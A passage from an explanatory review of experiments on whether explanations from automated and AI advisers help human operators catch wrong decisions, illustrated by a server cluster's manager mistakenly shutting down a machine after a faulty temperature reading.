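
The difference in wording is large, but the difference in content is two points in total across all 17 people, so it would disappear if two of them had each given one point less. Trapp and colleagues report no significance tests, and the 102 rankings are not independent because each person supplied six.

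Participants tended to prefer causal explanations when they were short of time, and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change the outcome and could make the suggested change. This is plausible for the cluster too, where an operator may want the reading and the rule in one short sentence during an outage, and may later ask what would have to change for B to stay on. But some of the preferences may reflect how informative the examples were. In one scene, the causal explanation for a silent speaker was only that no rule had run, while the counterfactual one showed that a meeting was keeping it off.

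Trapp and colleagues told participants before each scene that the explanations were factually correct. This kept doubts about accuracy from affecting the rankings, but the study therefore measured only which explanations people like to read. Someone might prefer the false counterfactual "B would have stayed on if it had been cooler" to a causal explanation that mentions the sensor, and researchers could not tell from the rankings that the preferred explanation was wrong.

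### How much of the field researchers have tested

Studies with participants remain uncommon. *Explainability in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Straub, Sihler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work whose explanations had been empirically evaluated to some extent. It found only a few publications, which differed widely in approach and often covered just one part of the explanation process. User studies are also uncommon in reinforcement learning. Towers and colleagues note that an earlier survey of 74 papers on explanations found only 16 that included them.

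Straub and colleagues also found a mismatch between researchers' stated aims and their evaluations, especially for aims such as trust and understanding. Beyer and colleagues suggest this is partly because studies with people take time, money and organisation, so many researchers prefer scores that a program can calculate during development. These scores measure properties such as an explanation's similarity to a reference text, its readability or its fidelity to the system. The field has no accepted standard for choosing among them, so results from different papers are hard to compare.

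Calculated scores suit some properties of an explanation. A program can test faithfulness by varying the manager's inputs, and asking operators for their opinion would add nothing. A program can also measure robustness, which means that small changes in the input do not greatly change the explanation, although Beyer and colleagues found no work on self-explainability that had done so. But none of these scores can show whether an operator has drawn the right conclusion from a message.

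In user studies of effectiveness, participants typically do a task twice, once with explanations and once without. This needs fewer people than separate groups do, but the second attempt benefits from practice. Half of the participants should therefore start with explanations and half without. The two tasks should also involve different faults, because someone who found a broken sensor in the first task would find it again in the second, whatever the message contained.

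An experiment on the cluster could also include a deliberately false explanation. One group of engineers would read the false message that B overheated, another would read that the thermometers disagreed, and a third would see only the log. All of them would rate their understanding, then choose which part to inspect first and predict what the manager would do if the sensor read 55 °C while B was really at 95 °C. If the first two groups gave similar ratings but the first group chose to inspect the fan, the ratings would have failed to distinguish the false explanation from the true one.

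## Experiments on whether explanations improve supervision

An engineer who can predict what the cluster's manager will do may still approve a bad decision. Supervision has several parts, each of which researchers can measure. The operator has to notice a problem, such as the latency of 340 ms, and trace it to its cause, the faulty sensor. The operator also has to accept the manager's correct decisions, override the wrong ones, and act before the delay does harm. An explanation can help with one part and hinder another. For example, a long message about the sensor might help the operator find the cause but delay the restart of B.

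Most experiments concentrate on whether people accept or override a system's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

### Higher accuracy with fewer errors caught

Suppose an operator reviews 100 of the manager's decisions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The counts below are invented.

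| | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions overridden | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 56 of 80 (70%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 65 |
| With explanations | 64 of 80 (80%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 71 |
| Accepting everything | 80 of 80 (100%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 80 |

With explanations, the operator accepts more right decisions and more wrong ones, and accuracy rises because most decisions are right. An operator who approved everything without looking would have the highest accuracy. The value of the explanations therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. They prevent eight needless overrides but lead the operator to accept two more wrong decisions, so they do net harm if a wrong decision is more than four times as harmful as a needless override. For shutdowns, a needless override may be the worse mistake, because overriding a correct shutdown could destroy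 B.

A recent experiment produced much the same pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave them verdicts based on photographs and technical details, and the researchers chose the cars so that 75 per cent of these verdicts were right. One group saw only the overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the details, with a written explanation for each of the three verdicts.

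The fuller display raised accuracy from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent. Participants accepted more of the correct verdicts (77.4 per cent, up from 67.8) but overrode fewer of the wrong ones (35.4 per cent, down from 43.8). The fall in overrides could be due to chance, since overrides did not differ significantly across the experiment's four groups. But when Mishra and colleagues pooled the groups, people who saw the separate verdicts overrode significantly fewer errors than those who did not. Every group would have done better by accepting every verdict.

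The separate verdicts resemble the readings from B's two thermometers. When the verdicts agreed, participants were more willing to accept the overall verdict, even though the researchers had designed the experiment so that agreement did not indicate whether the overall verdict was right. When the verdicts disagreed, participants decided much as they would have without seeing them. In the cluster, a disagreement between thermometers is evidence of a fault, but an operator who sees 95 °C and 55 °C may not act on it. Mishra and colleagues suggest stating what a disagreement means for the system's reliability. The manager could do this by adding that at least one of the thermometers must be wrong.

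### The plan, the reasons and the projected outcome

Much of the research on supervising machines follows the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In the model, an agent supports each of these with a different kind of information (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, 2018).

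| Level | What the agent shows | In the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and plan | "Moving B's load to A, then switching B off" |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "B's sensor reads 95 °C, and an overheated server must stop" |
| 3 | The outcome it projects, with the uncertainty | "Latency will probably exceed 200 ms" |

The levels are independent, so a display can include a projection without the reasons behind it. Chen and colleagues later extended the model to communication in both directions. A person who sees that a plan rests on three constraints, and knows that one no longer applies, should be able to tell the agent to ignore that constraint. The model does not require the agent to list every assumption, so a display could satisfy all three levels and still omit the manager's assumption that the sensor was reliable.

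### Supervising several unmanned vehicles

The best-known test of the model is *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016). College students directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended a first and a second plan. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions. In one block the agent showed only the basic plan, in another it added its reasoning, and in the third it also included projections and uncertainty. In three of the eight missions in each block, the agent's first plan was the wrong choice because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent.

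Participants got better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones as transparency rose through the three levels, and neither their workload nor their response time increased. But the agent was wrong in 37.5 per cent of missions, which gave participants a strong reason to check its recommendations. Its mistakes also concerned outside information, such as the commander's intent, which someone who knew it could compare with the agent's stated reasons.

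Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different interface and separated uncertainty from the other projections. According to Chen and colleagues, participants again performed best with the most information and their workload did not rise, but they took longer to respond. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), which evaluated a related interface, found that displaying uncertainty seemed to improve performance but make the interface less usable.

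Adding detail to an explanation can also remove its benefit. In experiments with RoboLeader, an agent that recommends route changes for a convoy of robotic vehicles, participants received a bare notice of the change, a notice with the reason ("Dense fog ahead"), or a notice with the reason and the age of the report ("1 hour"). When participants knew little about the alternative route, adding the reason made them less complacent and improved their choices. Adding the age as well brought complacency back to roughly the level of the bare notice. Chen and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since participants may not have known what to conclude from an hour-old report of fog.

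A series of Australian experiments used a more controlled version of the task. Participants chose between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. A program called the Recommender proposed one, but sometimes ignored or miscalculated the effect of something on the route, such as a thunderstorm. The more transparent display showed the Recommender's calculation, so participants could spot a missing storm symbol or a wrong number by comparing the display with the map.

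In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people a Recommender that was reliable in either 65 or 90 per cent of missions. Everyone saw the final scores, and half also saw how the Recommender had calculated them. To make a correct acceptance, participants had to accept a correct plan and judge whether the information behind it was accurate. Correct acceptances rose from 88 to 94 per cent when participants saw the calculation, correct decisions took 13.5 seconds instead of 18, and reported workload fell. People working with the less reliable Recommender made fewer correct acceptances than those with the more reliable one only when they could not see the calculation.

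The calculation did not help people catch the reliable Recommender's rare errors. They rejected 65 per cent of its wrong plans with the calculation and 67 per cent without it. People who saw the less reliable Recommender's calculations rejected 76 per cent of its wrong plans. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that participants examined the display less closely once the Recommender had proved dependable. The researchers did not track eye movements, so they could not rule out that participants had looked at the information and misunderstood it.

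*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people pay more attention to details they ask for than to details that are always on the screen, in two experiments with 73 and 88 students. Participants asked for the fuller display on only 39 and 43 per cent of missions, mostly the ones they found difficult, and were no better at telling right advice from wrong than with a display they could not change. In the first experiment, they did not ask for the details significantly more often on missions where mistakes cost them more of their bonus.

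Tatasciore and colleagues also combined the results of six experiments with this task. The more transparent display led to more correct acceptances, faster correct decisions, lower workload and higher trust. It did not improve the rate at which people rejected wrong advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with the Recommender. The combined analysis also found higher sensitivity, a measure of how well people distinguish right advice from wrong:

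d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose people accept 30 per cent of wrong advice with either display, while their acceptance of right advice rises from 88 to 92 per cent. Then d′ rises from 1.70 to 1.93, although they catch no more errors. An owner therefore cannot tell from a reported improvement in "accuracy" or "sensitivity" whether transparency stopped more bad decisions.

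Participants also gained little from being told how confident the Recommender was. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* compared displays with and without this information and found that it did not improve accuracy. The "98%" in the message about B's sensor may likewise help the operator less than the two temperature readings do.

### Reviews and professional operators

The vehicle experiments used students or other novices, as most experiments in the field do. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) screened 1,575 papers on safety-critical work and found 17 with experiments that tested different degrees of transparency. Twelve of the 17 used non-experts, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

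Transparency was helpful overall, but its effects depended on the operator's task. When people responded to an agent's proposals, transparency tended to improve their decisions without adding to their workload. It also tended to help people who supervised an agent and could step in. The results were unclear when people only watched, and few of the experiments with that task measured performance. The review covers work published up to January 2021, so it omits most of the Australian experiments that found no improvement in catching errors.

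The most relevant evidence for a control room comes from Skraaning and Jamieson, who ran three experiments with licensed nuclear operators. In the first two, displays showed what the automation was doing next to the components it controlled. Operators responded faster to disturbances, detected more deviations and reported lower workload. In the second experiment, operators who were also told which equipment had failed and why rated their own awareness of the situation higher than those told only what had failed or nothing at all.

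In the third experiment, an agent ran the whole plant through a start-up, and separate screens displayed its activities. Operators with these screens, however, detected fewer deviations and checked information less often than operators without them. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not watch the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the new screens drew their attention. An account of the manager's reasoning could similarly distract the cluster's operator from the latency it is supposed to explain. Placing the sensor's reading beside B's status on the existing console might avoid this.

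In another of the reviewed experiments, airline pilots checked an agent's landing plans less often when its display was more transparent. Checking less saves time if the display already contains what the pilots would have looked up, but it is dangerous if the display repeats the agent's mistake, and the number of checks alone is not enough to tell which is the case.

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from a system that avoids collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in this kind of work affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. Besides interpreting the display, a supervising navigator must also decide when to take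 the helm.

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), air traffic controllers commented aloud as they watched two computer agents, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated traffic. A display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to its decision. Hawk had treated one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it. A controller pointed out that the gap was closing at only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing", so Hawk was being too cautious. The display let the controller identify the error behind Hawk's instruction as well as object to the instruction itself. The sessions are good evidence that controllers can diagnose errors this way, but the researchers had invited them to look for flaws and did not measure how often they would find one while handling traffic themselves.

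### When explanations persuade and when they help people check

Studies of AI advice in other fields also give reason for concern. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with people recruited online as they judged tutoring decisions. When the AI was wrong, both groups made more mistakes with its suggestions than without them. If the AI gave only a wrong label, the tutors erred in 66 per cent of cases and the online recruits in 76 per cent. When it added written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people shown text explanations switched to a wrong suggestion in 73 per cent of cases if they had no AI experience, but in only 37 per cent if they did. Experienced users switched most often when shown bar charts, in 59 per cent of cases.

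In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. They accept that many experiments have found no reduction in over-reliance, but dispute that people will inevitably trust anything that comes with an explanation. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task alone, so participants had little reason to use it.

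Researchers used mazes to test whether explanations improve supervision, in five studies involving 731 people. A simulated AI named one of four exits and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw its route highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so participants could spot the error by following the route, without solving the maze.

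The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were grids of 50 by 50 squares, but made no difference in small and medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a benefit in the medium mazes, so an explanation apparently has to save a lot of effort to reduce over-reliance. In further studies, written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to check than a highlighted route and reduced over-reliance less, and participants accepted fewer wrong answers when accuracy earned them more money.

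A simplified version of their argument is that checking is worthwhile when

q × L > c

where q is the chance that the advice is wrong, L is the loss from accepting a wrong decision, and c is the cost of a check that reliably finds the error. This also fits the result of Gegoff and colleagues, because a more reliable Recommender lowers q. It fits less well with the bonus in the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, where a larger loss did not lead people to seek more information. People may respond to the effort in front of them more readily than to a penalty they might incur later.

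The two sets of results differ mainly in whether the explanation exposes the error. A route through a wall is obviously wrong. A paragraph arguing that a car is fairly priced gives the reader more reasons to agree, but the reader still has to value the car to know whether the argument is sound. The Recommender's calculation is an intermediate case because the error was visible, but finding it meant comparing several symbols and numbers with a map in under a minute.

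The mazes also favoured explanations because the highlighted route always revealed the mistake. An explanation of B's shutdown would reveal the mistake only if it included the second thermometer's reading. An operator told only that "B overheated" has to find out B's temperature, which takes about as much work as diagnosing the fault without help, but can check "B's sensor read 95 °C while a second probe read 55 °C" in seconds. The engineers who used Log-Insight to investigate live incidents similarly valued hypotheses that came with figures they could look up.

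Designers can also force people to think, for instance by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but also less likely to accept correct advice. When a cluster's latency is above its limit, a compulsory wait would also delay the operator's response.

### Rare faults in real operations

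Advice in these experiments was often wrong: in 37.5 per cent of missions in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, for 25 per cent of the used cars and in 20 per cent of the mazes. If the cluster's manager made 20 decisions a day and one in 1,000 was wrong, its operator would meet a wrong decision about once every 50 days. By the simplified inequality, if a mistake causes a loss of 100 units, a check is worth up to 20 units of effort when a fifth of decisions are wrong, but only 0.1 when one in 1,000 is. An explanation that prompted people to check in the laboratory might therefore go unread at work unless checking it took almost no effort.

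Participants also knew when they had a decision to judge. The experimenters presented one case at a time, and in the used-car experiment kept each on the screen for at least 20 seconds. In the Australian experiments, participants learned after every mission whether the advice had been right. An operator, by contrast, may be dealing with something else when the manager acts, and may never hear that an approved decision was wrong. Noticing the problem, which comes before judging advice, is therefore the part of supervision these experiments cover least.

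Real errors may also be harder to detect than staged ones, because automation may err most often on the problems operators are least able to judge for themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues spread the AI's mistakes evenly over short and long routes so that participants would not see a pattern. In a ship-avoidance task, *Transparent systems, opaque results* instead made an automated aid err more often on harder problems, because imperfect automation plausibly does so in practice.

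Using professionals would not remove all these differences, and experiments with novices do not always overstate the value of explanations. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the fuller display improved discrimination only in the last block, after participants had practised, so trained operators might gain more from it. Professionals can also recognise an implausible reason, as the air traffic controllers did. But the tutors lost their advantage when they read the AI's written reasoning, so expertise is not a dependable safeguard. Studies with realistic equipment can still rely on novices. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) closely simulated the control room of a formaldehyde plant and gave one of four groups AI decision support, but most of its 92 participants were master's students.

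The finding most likely to carry over is that explanations increase acceptance more easily than they improve error detection, because it recurs across quite different tasks. The percentages are much less transferable. At one wrong decision every 50 days, an owner who wanted a figure for the cluster would need almost seven years to collect 50 mistakes, so it would be more practical to stage faults on a test cluster, much as the Livingstone 2 team did with its diagnosis program in orbit. The owner could feed the manager a false temperature during an ordinary shift, without telling the operator when, and record whether the operator noticed the problem, traced it to the sensor and corrected the decision in time. Some trials should involve a server that really is too hot, because otherwise an operator who overrode every shutdown would get a perfect score.
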